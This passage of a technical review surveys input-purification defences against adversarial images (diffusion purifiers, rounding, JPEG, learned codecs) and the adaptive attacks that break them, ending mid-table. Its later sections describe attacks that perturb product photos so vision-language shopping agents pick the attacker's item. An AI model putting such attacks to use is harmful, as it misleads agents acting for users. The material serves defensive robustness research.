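### PGD with averaging against AutoAttack

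Most researchers who test diffusion purifiers now prefer PGD with EOT to AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Dou and colleagues' best purifier scores 75.83% under AutoAttack but 62.13% under PGD with EOT, although both attacks used full gradients. In another test, with an l2 budget of 1 and gradient averaging in both attacks, the gap was only four points (73.59% and 69.57%). Du and colleagues found hardly any difference between ordinary PGD and AutoAttack's self-tuning version when both averaged exact gradients over 20 draws. The averaging therefore seems to matter more than how the attack sets its step size.

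Attacks that only query the model are the least effective. In Dou and colleagues' test, DiffPure's accuracy was 89.15% both on clean images and under Square Attack, the random search included in AutoAttack. It rose to 90.51% under another query attack. A randomised system gives slightly different answers to the same query, which makes it hard to tell whether a change has helped the attack.

### Noise removal or randomness

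Nie and colleagues argue that DiffPure works because noise drowns out the perturbation and the denoiser then restores a clean image. Liu and colleagues dispute this in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), attributing most of the robustness to randomness. When the attacker also knew the random numbers the purifier would draw, they found that accuracy was much lower. On this view, the purifier is rather poor at removing adversarial perturbations and works mainly because the attacker doesn't know those numbers in advance.

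Randomness can help a defender by making each gradient noisy, which EOT can overcome by averaging. It also means that a single perturbation has to work against many different purifications, and averaging doesn't remove that constraint. DiffPure's remaining 42% was measured with averaging over 20 draws, so some of it may come from this constraint, but more draws or a better optimiser could still lower the figure.

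Wang and colleagues examined the purifiers themselves. They added random noise of ±16/255 to an image in five different patterns, purified each version ten times, and compared the average results with the purified original. They sorted the output pixels into three groups:

- **Purified:** the output hardly changes under any of the patterns.
- **Smooth:** the output always shifts in the same direction, whether the added noise was positive or negative at that pixel.
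- **Sensitive:** the output still depends on the added noise.

Stronger purifiers had fewer sensitive pixels, but most of the others were smooth and relatively few were purified. Wang and colleagues conclude that purification rarely returns an image to its clean state, and mostly suppresses perturbations or redirects them. This fits Liu and colleagues' view that the denoising itself is imperfect, but the evidence is indirect because the test used random noise rather than attacks. All five comparisons also share one baseline, the average of ten purifications of the original. If that average is too high at some pixel, all five differences there will be too low, and the pixel may count as smooth even if the added noise had no effect on the purifier's output.

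Their transfer test is more direct. They optimised perturbations through a small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers. With an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a budget of 4/255, the perturbations succeeded against DiffPure on 63.6% of images, compared with 6.0% for a plain attack on the classifier alone. If an attacker needed to know a purifier's randomness, perturbations made for a different purifier should have failed far more often. Different diffusion purifiers evidently leave many of the same perturbations in place.

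### Newer purifiers and how their designers tested them

Many later purifiers give the denoiser extra guidance. Singh and Subramanyam (2023), in *Language Guided Adversarial Purification*, used a captioning model to describe the input and steered the diffusion model with the caption, since captions often stay correct under attacks aimed at the classifier. They reported 71.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the attacker ignored the purifier, and 44.96% under BPDA with EOT. The later results on BPDA suggest that exact gradients would lower the 44.96% further.

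Nguyen and colleagues' NADD, from January 2026, adds much more noise than DiffPure and then pulls the image back towards the input. They reason that an output too close to an attacked input will contain the perturbation again, while one too far away may show something else. NADD therefore picks a target at a random distance from the input, between a minimum and a maximum, so that the possible targets form a ring. Each early denoising step produces a weighted average:

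new image = (1 − w) · denoised image + w · target.

The weight w shrinks as the noise decreases and is zero in the final steps. NADD also injects extra noise during denoising. A faster kind of diffusion model reduces the number of steps to 29 on ImageNet. Purifying an image therefore takes 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's purifier, which runs the diffusion process eight times.

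NADD scored 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, 2.07 points above the previous best result its designers knew of. It uses so few steps that they could compute full gradients. They also prove that NADD's output can stay within the maximum distance with high probability, but their bound for the minimum distance guarantees a probability of only about 0.5% with 38 steps. Neither bound concerns the predicted class, so the proof is not a certificate. They conjecture that extra noise helps by misleading white-box attackers, but AutoAttack tends to overestimate this kind of protection.

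Dou and colleagues' AMRM-Pure, published in July 2026, uses reconstruction error to purify images. A masked autoencoder hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the others. Adversarial perturbations make the reconstruction worse by disturbing the network's estimate of which patches belong together. AMRM-Pure changes the input in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the error, which is PGD in reverse. The strongest version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on masked images.

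| Purifier (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, PGD with EOT) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.50% | 42.20% |
| ADBM, a diffusion model fine-tuned for purification | 91.90% | 47.70% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT | 92.03% | 50.57% |
| ADDT, Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained purifier | 89.94% | 55.76% |
| AMRM-Pure with MaskDiT, fine-tuned for classification | 93.11% | 62.13% |

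The figures for DiffPure and ADBM were measured with a larger classifier than the other three were. The fine-tuning in the last row adds more than 11 points, so a good part of that purifier's robustness comes from extra training.

Dou and colleagues compare their best purifier with adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, where the purifier leads by 75.83% to 63.35%. But AutoAttack, though strong against ordinary networks, is weak against randomised purifiers. When each defence is scored under the attack that is stronger against it, the purifier's 62.13% is slightly below the network's 63.35%. The network was trained on a million extra images that the purifier did not use, but it needs only one pass per prediction.

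Even the 62.13% figure may be too high. According to the published formula, each AMRM-Pure step moves a pixel by a fixed amount, up or down depending only on the sign of a gradient. Like rounding, the sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so an attack using BPDA with a smooth substitute for the sign function might work better than one using exact gradients.

### Purifiers in front of an AI agent

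All these tests use single pictures and a classifier. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November, tested purifiers in front of a vision-language agent, an AI system that looks at a web page or photograph and acts on it. Their agent uses the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, so anyone who supplies content for a page can compute perturbations against it. They gave it two tasks:

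- **TextVQA:** the agent answers questions about photographs that contain text. The attacker may change the whole photograph by up to 8/255 per pixel.
- **Web shop:** the agent chooses a requested product from five on a page of 960 × 540 pixels. The attacker may change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, to make the agent choose it.

A change of 64/255 is visible, but two annotators recognised the altered products at least as well as the originals. The main test is grey-box, meaning the attacker knows the agent's model but not the defence.

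Most of the results concern Divide and Conquer (DC), a 2025 purifier that adds more noise (level 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1) to the parts of an image that attract the model's attention and less (0.2) elsewhere. DC-4 is a fast version with four denoising steps. Lin and colleagues compared it with two other diffusion purifiers: SSNI, which estimates a suitable noise level for each input, and DiffCAP, which keeps adding noise until a stopping rule applies.

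**Resolution.** The diffusion model accepts images of 256 × 256 pixels, and DC's original program shrinks every input to that size. This makes small text unreadable. Lin and colleagues instead cut each input into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels and purified the tiles at their original resolution. They measured the clean cost, the loss of accuracy when there is no attack, in percentage points:

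| Purifier | TextVQA | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| DC-4 steps, input resized | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| DC-4, native resolution | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| DC with 200 steps, native resolution | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| SSNI, native resolution | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DiffCAP, native resolution | −0.8 | 1.0 |

DC-4's loss of only 4.0 points depends on a vote over 20 purified copies. When the agent averages its scores over four copies instead, the loss is 10.8 points, about the same as with the 200-step version. Each copy takes 1.41 seconds, so 20 copies need about 28 seconds of computation per question. On a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, resizing lowered the score by 58.8 points and DC-4 at native resolution lowered it by about 26.5. Tiling therefore helped on both models, but the loss was small only on the first.

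A purifier is worth its computation only if it does better than simple processing. Lin and colleagues compared DC-4 with JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and adding Gaussian noise. For a fair comparison, they made each method as strong as possible without lowering accuracy on clean images more than DC-4 did.

Lin and colleagues "web-hardened" some of the web-shop attacks by optimising them to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. DC-4 kept 85.0% accuracy against these attacks, and the best lightweight method kept 40.0%. The figures were 87.5% and 40.0% against a larger set that included the hardened attacks. Adding attacks cannot make a defence safer, so the small rise for DC-4 reflects how the test selected and scored the attacks, and it is well within the margin of error for 60 pages. On a separate set of 273 pages, DC-4 scored 83.2% and the best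 lightweight method 44.0%. The gap was similar for the second model against the hardened attacks (78.3% and 28.3%).

Very strong JPEG compression, at quality 10, reached 68.3% accuracy under attack but lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points. JPEG's protection also depends on which compression levels the attacker prepares for. On TextVQA, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% accuracy against a set of attacks, some of which were hardened against qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy fell to 57.1% when Lin and colleagues added an attack hardened against qualities down to 10.

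**Noise level.** DC and SSNI both try to work out from the input where or how strongly to purify, but Lin and colleagues found no benefit from either. Without its attention mask, DC-4 scored 84.2% instead of 87.5%, a difference within the margin of error. SSNI scored 56.7%, while a fixed noise level with the same clean cost scored 75.0%. The perturbations in this test often look like ordinary image content, and SSNI's estimate hardly changed when they were present. What mattered was the overall level of noise:

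| Fixed noise level | Clean cost (points) | Grey-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

These results show the trade-off in t on a practical task. Up to t = 0.3, more noise removes more of the attack, but at 0.4 the noise destroys so much of the image that accuracy falls with or without an attack.

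A defender also can't avoid losing accuracy on clean inputs by purifying only the regions that matter. Purifying just the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, because the photos, where the attack would be placed, also contain the information the agent uses to make its choice.

**Adaptive attacks.** Lin and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attack ran 60 steps of PGD on each page, with exact gradients through the diffusion purifiers, two random draws per step, and BPDA for JPEG:

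| Defence (web shop, 64/255) | Clean cost (points) | Grey-box accuracy | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |

JPEG and Gaussian noise lost most of their protective effect. On a smaller set of 20 pages, SSNI fell from 45% to 30% and DiffCAP from 25% to 10%. DC-4 fell by 30 points but still did much better than the methods that need little compute.

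The adaptive figures for the diffusion purifiers are upper bounds on their true robustness, and probably looser than those for JPEG. The attacker's gradient has to pass through every denoising step on every tile that covers the altered photo, with new random noise each time, so 60 attack steps may not be enough to find the best perturbation. Lin and colleagues checked this on 20 pages by continuing the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so the shorter attack had stopped too early. Accuracy with DC-4 fell only from 97.5% to 95%.

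A second check, on ten pages, varied the perturbation budget. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The small rise at 24/255 is a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, though a difference of one page could explain it. At 128/255, the attacker could blend the wrong product's photo half and half with a photo of the requested one, so an attack that fails on 30% of pages may be missing perturbations that work. Neither check covered the version of DC-4 with extra noise, so its 80.8%, the study's best result against adaptive attacks, is also one of the least tested.

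## Rounding, compressing and re-encoding the input

The input defences that need the least computation store each pixel with fewer brightness levels, compress the image, or write its values in another format. They use no generative model and are meant to remove small perturbations by discarding detail.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value with i bits instead of the usual eight. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, multiply a value between 0 and 1 by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1 again:

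g(x) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · x) / (2ⁱ − 1).

At 3 bits, this gives eight levels, each 1/7 or about 0.143 above the last. A pixel jumps from one level to the next when its value crosses the midpoint between them. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, or 0.031, two pixels of similar brightness can fare very differently:

| Pixel value | Rounded value | Range within the budget | Rounded value after the attack |
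|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.286 | 0.269 to 0.331 | 0.286 |
| 0.34 | 0.286 | 0.309 to 0.371 | 0.286 or 0.429 |

The nearest midpoint above both pixels is 0.357. The attacker cannot push the first pixel that far, so rounding removes the perturbation. An increase of less than 0.02 pushes the second pixel past the midpoint, and rounding turns that increase into a change of 0.143, over four times the attacker's budget. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a badly built rounding step may enlarge a perturbation in this way.

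If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the changes that rounding removes are offset by those it enlarges. Suppose an attacker can brighten each pixel by up to 0.031 before it is rounded to one of eight levels. About 22% of pixels lie within 0.031 below one of the seven midpoints between levels, so the attacker can push them up a full level, a rise of 0.143. The other pixels round to the same level as before. The average rise is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without rounding, so an attacker can shift the score of a linear classifier with thousands of inputs about as far as before. Rounding helps only when few pixels lie near a midpoint.

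MNIST is such a case, because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. If the defender keeps a single bit and sets the threshold at 0.5, a change of 0.30 cannot affect any pixel that started below 0.20 or above 0.80. The rounding hardly harms clean images either. Xu and colleagues tested several bit depths against nine to eleven attacks per dataset, all by an attacker unaware of the rounding:

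| Dataset | Bits per value | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 (no rounding) | 99.43% | 13.00% |
| MNIST | 1 | 99.33% | 62.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 (no rounding) | 94.84% | 2.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 94.55% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 93.11% | 44.82% |
| ImageNet | 8 (no rounding) | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 68.00% | 52.11% |

The MNIST average combines very different results for different attacks. One-bit rounding raised accuracy from zero to 100% against the strongest l-infinity attack, but left it at zero against the strongest l0 attack, because that attack turns a few pixels from black to white and rounding keeps them white. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, works better against isolated changes like these. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy against the same l0 attack from zero to at least 85%.

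Xu and colleagues do not recommend rounding as a defence on its own, and they explain how to defeat it. An image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51 looks uniformly grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. This attack requires being able to change each pixel by about 0.5. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that much smaller changes suffice. Its attack optimises the image as usual, but checks during the optimisation whether the rounded version is misclassified too. It found adversarial examples with small distortions for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at 3 bits.

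### Comparing predictions before and after

Xu and colleagues instead use rounding to detect attacks. Their method, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original input and on a simplified ("squeezed") copy, and adds up the differences between the two sets of class probabilities p:

score = Σᵢ |p(x)ᵢ − p(squeezed x)ᵢ|.

The score ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier with three classes returns (0.90, 0.10, 0) for an image and (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) for its squeezed copy. The score is 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.05 = 1.50. With several squeezers, the system takes the highest score and rejects the input if that score exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of clean training images exceed it. Their best CIFAR-10 detector, which combined 5-bit rounding with two kinds of smoothing, had a threshold of 1.14 and would reject this image.

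The best detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they caught at least 98% of those made by Carlini and Wagner's slow, carefully optimised attacks, but only 21% of those made with a single gradient step. Rounding also has to be mild enough not to change predictions on clean inputs. One-bit rounding changed so many of these predictions on CIFAR-10 that the detection threshold had to be set at 1.9997, and the detector caught 1.3% of attacks.

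Again, none of these attacks was designed to evade the defence. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that the classifier puts in the same wrong class with and without squeezing, which keeps the detector's score low. Xu and colleagues argue that this extra requirement makes attacks considerably harder, but concede that they cannot guarantee attacks will fail.

### Thermometer encoding

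Thermometer encoding keeps the rounding but changes the format of the result. With l levels, it replaces a pixel value x by l binary digits, of which the k-th is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise.

With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the six thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6. The row of ones gets longer as brightness increases, like the liquid in a thermometer.

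The designers wanted to break the largely linear behaviour that, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, makes neural networks vulnerable. An ordinary first layer multiplies a pixel's brightness by a weight, so its response grows in proportion to the brightness. With a thermometer code, each digit has its own weight, so the layer can learn any staircase-shaped response. Its response might jump when a pixel passes 0.1 and stay constant above that.

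Changing the format does not affect which pixels an attacker can push across a boundary. With a budget of 0.031, an attacker cannot change the code for a pixel value of 0.66, but can raise a value of 0.69 to 0.72, which changes the seventh digit of its code from 0 to 1.

Ordinary PGD cannot search over binary digits, so the designers built their own attack for encoded inputs and used it both for testing and for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results and then attacked the networks with BPDA:

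| CIFAR-10 network, l-infinity 8/255 | Designers' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | – | 47% |

With the encoding alone, accuracy fell to 1% even at half the perturbation budget. The reported 80% accuracy was already suspect because adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%, a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues attribute the 30% accuracy, well below that of adversarial training alone, to the weak attack the designers used in training.

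### When rounding can work

The contrast between MNIST and photographs led Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, to ask what rounding requires of the data. They first measured plain bit-depth reduction under BPDA, replacing the staircase in the backward pass with a smooth weighted average of the levels. In this table, 256 levels means no rounding, and eight levels is the 3-bit rounding of the earlier example:

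| Dataset | Levels | Ordinary network: clean | Under attack | Adversarially trained: clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (budget 0.3) | 256 | 99.17% | 0.00% | 98.40% | 92.72% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST (0.1) | 256 | 91.18% | 0.00% | 86.26% | 71.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 77.18% | 38.07% | 82.68% | 66.52% |
| CIFAR-10 (2/255 and 8/255) | 256 | 95.01% | 4.20% | 87.25% | 45.50% |
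| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% | 86.51% | 46.80% |
| Traffic signs (8/255) | 256 | 97.35% | 7.83% | 94.11% | 74.34% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 95.06% | 18.28% | 93.08% | 74.46% |

For CIFAR-10, the smaller budget applies to the ordinary network and the larger one to the adversarially trained network. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

MNIST is the only dataset on which rounding greatly improves both networks with almost no drawback. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowers the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 14 points and makes the adversarially trained one less robust. On CIFAR-10, it lowers the ordinary network's clean accuracy by 11 points and raises its accuracy under attack by five, at a quarter of the usual attack budget. Retraining that network on rounded images raised its accuracy under attack to 28.13%, but part of this gain may come from the retraining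 itself.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference by whether pixel values form well-separated clusters. They analyse an idealised dataset in which every pixel is one of a few true values, or codewords, plus some noise. The codewords are at least Γ apart and the noise is at most Γ/8. The defender doesn't know the codewords but estimates each from training data with an error of at most ν, where ν is less than Γ/16. The theorem covers any attack with a budget of up to 5ν. In the worst case, the distance from an attacked pixel to the estimate of its own codeword is

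noise + attack + estimation error < Γ/8 + 5Γ/16 + Γ/16 = Γ/2.

By the same calculation, the pixel is more than Γ/2 from every other estimate. Rounding to the nearest estimate therefore always picks the right codeword, whatever the attacker does. The classifier only has to tolerate the estimation error ν, which is a fifth of the attacker's budget. For black and white pixels, Γ is 1, and the theorem holds for budgets up to about 0.31. Real MNIST digits do not quite satisfy its conditions, because pixels at the edges of pen strokes are grey.

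The same reasoning gives a certificate for a particular image. The defender lists, for each pixel, every codeword that an attacker can reach within the budget ε. A codeword c is on the list if

|x − c| < |x − c*| + 2ε,

where c* is the codeword nearest to x. With codewords 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.3, a pixel at 0.10 has only one entry, since 0.90 is more than 0.10 + 0.60. A pixel at 0.35 has two, since 0.65 is less than 0.35 + 0.60. The defender then runs the classifier on every combination of listed codewords. If all the predictions are correct, no attack within the budget can succeed.

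Each pixel with two entries doubles the number of combinations, so 30 of them already require about a billion predictions. Chen and colleagues set a limit on the number of combinations for each budget, between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰ in their attack tests, and counted an image as uncertified if it exceeded the limit:

| MNIST budget | Certified | Some combination misclassified | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
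| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

The figure at 0.10 beat the 94.18% that Chen and colleagues give as the best earlier result, which came from a much more elaborate method. At the usual budget of 0.3, nearly all images had too many combinations to check, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the certified 4.31% and the roughly 97% that they measured under attack.

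CIFAR-10 does not come close to satisfying the theorem's conditions. Its training images contain about four million distinct colours, and Chen and colleagues found no separate clusters when they plotted samples of them. Using few codewords makes images of different classes identical after rounding, which lowers clean accuracy, but using many puts the codewords so close together that an attacker can easily move pixels between them. For a typical CIFAR-10 image and a set of 300 colours, the attacker could choose among about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images. An ordinary classifier makes mistakes very close to almost every input, so it will probably misclassify some of these. This last step is plausible but not proven, though it fits the measurements.

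It also applies to thermometer encoding, as Chen and colleagues point out, because the encoding rounds to evenly spaced levels too.

### Codebooks fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels are a poor choice if the data cluster elsewhere. Imagine one-pixel images whose brightness is near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 makes the classes identical, while codewords at 0.6 and 1 would keep them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore tried codebooks, sets of codewords chosen from the training images:

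1. Count how often each colour occurs in the training images.
2. Add the most frequent colour to the codebook, and discard all colours within a distance r of it.
3. Repeat until the codebook has k colours.

At test time, the system replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the codebook. With 300 colours on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 7.6% under attack at 2/255, up from 4.2% without rounding. An adversarially trained network scored 46.9% at 8/255, up from 45.5%. A standard clustering algorithm gave nearly the same results. The counting method had picked colours along the line of greys, where CIFAR-10 pixels are densest, and these represent strong colours badly.

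After adversarial retraining on images rounded to 50 colours, the network resisted nearly all attacks on its training images but fewer than half of those on test images. Chen and colleagues suggest that the training corrects the labels of the rounded images an attacker can reach from the training data, but that an attacker starting from a new image reaches different rounded images.

Randomised discretisation adds noise before rounding, which makes a general robustness bound possible. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add Gaussian noise to the image, replace each pixel by one of a few values and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Let P be the distribution of the rounded images that the system can produce from the clean input, and Q the distribution from the attacked one. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P,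 Q), measures how easily an observer could tell the two apart. For any classifier, a standard inequality gives

probability correct on attacked input ≥ probability correct on clean input − √(KL(P, Q) / 2).

Rounding can only reduce the divergence, because it discards information. How much it does so again depends on where the pixels lie. Take noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a perturbation of 8/255 and rounding to black or white at 0.5:

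| Pixel value | Divergence with noise only | Divergence after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.00004 |
| 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.031 |

If the noise is independent across pixels and the rounding levels are fixed, the divergences of the individual pixels add up. For 784 pixels at 0.10, the total after rounding is about 0.033, so the attack can lower the probability of a correct answer by at most 13 percentage points. Without rounding, the total would be 39. For 784 pixels at 0.50, it would be 24 even with rounding. In both cases the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 percentage points. The noise gives a guarantee for every image, but for a high-dimensional image the guarantee is useful only if most pixels are far from a rounding boundary.

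Zhang and Liang also reported that, in experiments on ImageNet under PGD, their defence was more robust than adversarially trained networks of the time. The bound does not imply this result.

Vector quantisation applies a codebook to groups of numbers instead of single pixels. Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, extended randomised discretisation to image patches. They obtained a guarantee of the same kind and reported results comparable to or better than other defences under PGD. Patches can follow the structure of a picture more closely than single colours. But Chen and colleagues expect their argument to apply to patches too, since patches of photographs would also have to form well-separated clusters for the defence to work.

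### Rounding inside the network

Engineers often round, or quantise, a network's weights and activations to make it smaller and faster, but Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that conventionally quantised networks were more vulnerable to adversarial examples than the originals. They attribute this to errors being amplified across layers, so that a tiny perturbation of the input can grow at every layer. If each layer enlarged it by a factor of 1.5, a change of 0.03 would exceed 1.7 after ten layers. Rounding removes changes that are small compared with its step, but by then this one is large enough to push activations across rounding boundaries, and rounding enlarges it further.

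Their remedy is to train the network so that its layers do not enlarge differences between inputs. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the outputs of a layer should satisfy

‖layer(x′) − layer(x)‖ ≤ d.

The perturbation then stays small enough for rounding to remove some of it. The defence therefore acts in training as well as on the activations, so compressing an existing network does not provide its benefit alone.

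### JPEG and the transformations of Guo and colleagues

JPEG rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values. It divides the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides each pattern's strength by a step size and rounds the result. Lower quality settings use larger steps, especially for fine patterns, to which people are less sensitive.

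Suppose a pattern has strength 22 and a step size of 10. JPEG stores 2, and the decoder returns 20. If an attack raises the strength to 24, the decoder still returns 20, but an attack that raises it to 26 makes the decoder return 30. JPEG can therefore remove or enlarge a perturbation, as bit-depth reduction can. An attacker can also target the coarse patterns, whose steps are smaller. In their agent study, Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.19 and 0.26 on the two tasks) between the share of pattern strengths that rounding was predicted to restore and accuracy under attack.

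JPEG is one of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues tested on ImageNet:

| Transformation | What it does | How Athalye and colleagues attacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | enlarges random parts of the image | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | rounds each colour value | BPDA |
| JPEG compression | rounds the strengths of wave patterns | BPDA |
| Total variance minimisation | drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | BPDA and EOT |
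| Image quilting | rebuilds the image from pieces of clean images | BPDA and EOT |

After dropping pixels at random, total variance minimisation looks for an image z that makes the following sum small:

Σ over the kept pixels of (z − x)² + λ · (sum of differences between neighbouring pixels of z).

The first term keeps z close to the input, the second makes it smooth, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have brightness 0.20 and an attacker raises the middle one to 0.23. If the system happens to drop that pixel, the smoothest replacement is 0.20, which removes the perturbation. If it keeps the pixel, smoothing removes only part of the change.

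Image quilting, much like a codebook, replaces each small patch of the input with a similar patch from a database of clean images. It joins overlapping patches along a line where the seam is least visible. The result contains only patches from clean images, but the attacker still influences which ones the system chooses.

Guo and colleagues reported that the strongest of these defences kept over 60% accuracy when the l2 length of the perturbation was 1% of that of the image. They could not successfully attack the defences with full knowledge of them, and thought it particularly important that the attacker did not know the random draws. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 60% accuracy with a different classifier. Their own attacks then reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% with perturbations of the same size, and made the classifier assign every image the wrong class they had chosen.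 Guo and colleagues told them that quilting might do better if the attacker did not know exactly how it worked, but Kerckhoffs' principle rules out relying on that kind of secrecy.

### Learned compression

Newer image codecs use neural networks. An encoder network turns the picture into a compact code, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture from that code. Some codecs are trained only to keep the output close to the original, which tends to blur fine texture. Others are also trained for realism, so the decoder replaces lost texture with invented detail, such as plausible leaves on a tree.

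*Keep It Real* (2025) tests whether such codecs protect an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Its strongest attacks compute gradients through the codec itself or use BPDA, with a separate network trained to imitate the codec in the backward pass. The following figures are for ten PGD steps at 8/255:

| Codec | Clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of the codec | Gradients through the codec | Imitation network |
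|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| Hyperprior (not trained for realism) | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC (Hyperprior's realistic counterpart) | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 7.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 26.64% |

The Hyperprior codec is a clear example of obfuscated gradients. An attack that used the codec's gradients had no effect, while one made without knowledge of the codec did considerable damage. Replacing the gradients with random numbers barely changed the result, which confirms that they contained no useful information.

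CRDR is more interesting because a single setting controls its realism. The more realistic version does better on clean images and under every attack tested. The researchers argue that realistic output stays within the distribution the classifier was trained on, and that the invented detail obscures the perturbation. They conclude that the robustness comes from realism rather than obfuscated gradients.

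Their own longer attacks weaken the second half of that conclusion. On a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy for the realistic version of CRDR kept falling as the number of PGD steps rose:

| PGD steps | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Most of the apparent robustness at 8/255 was due to stopping the attack too early. The loss around an attacked image was about six times as uneven with either version of CRDR as without a codec, so some masking remains. Realism still helps after 400 attack steps, since the less realistic version scores only 7.68% at 4/255. But adversarially trained ImageNet networks exceed 40% at that budget under AutoAttack. Putting the realistic codec in front of eleven robust models from RobustBench made every one less accurate.

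Compressing an image repeatedly does not solve the problem. Accuracy dropped sharply when the attack computed its gradients through fewer rounds of compression, which indicates that this variant's high scores came largely from gradient masking. Learned codecs are faster than diffusion purifiers, however. CRDR takes 1.5 seconds to process 100 images on a graphics processor, while the diffusion purifier of Lee and Kim takes over an hour.

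### JPEG in front of an AI agent

JPEG compression is still commonly used to test attacks on models that take both images and text as input, but it does little against attacks that do not depend on fine detail. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tests transfer attacks on open models of this type. JPEG lowered the average success rate of an existing attack from 77.58% to 58.18%, but a new attack that builds its perturbation from larger structures still succeeded 70.08% of the time.

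Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, examined agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They tested the agents in a web shop with five products, a setup that Lin and colleagues later adapted. The attacker can change one product's photo by up to 8/255 per pixel, but cannot control where it appears or which products surround it. Their attack, PRAC, alters the photo to concentrate the model's attention on that product, rather than to produce a particular answer. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input counts.

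Without an attack, the agents picked the attacker's product about 20% of the time on average, although the rate varied widely between products. Seip and Hein measured how far this rate rose, first with the original attack and then with one optimised through a differentiable approximation of JPEG:

| Model | No attack | PRAC | PRAC, then JPEG | PRAC optimised through JPEG, then JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
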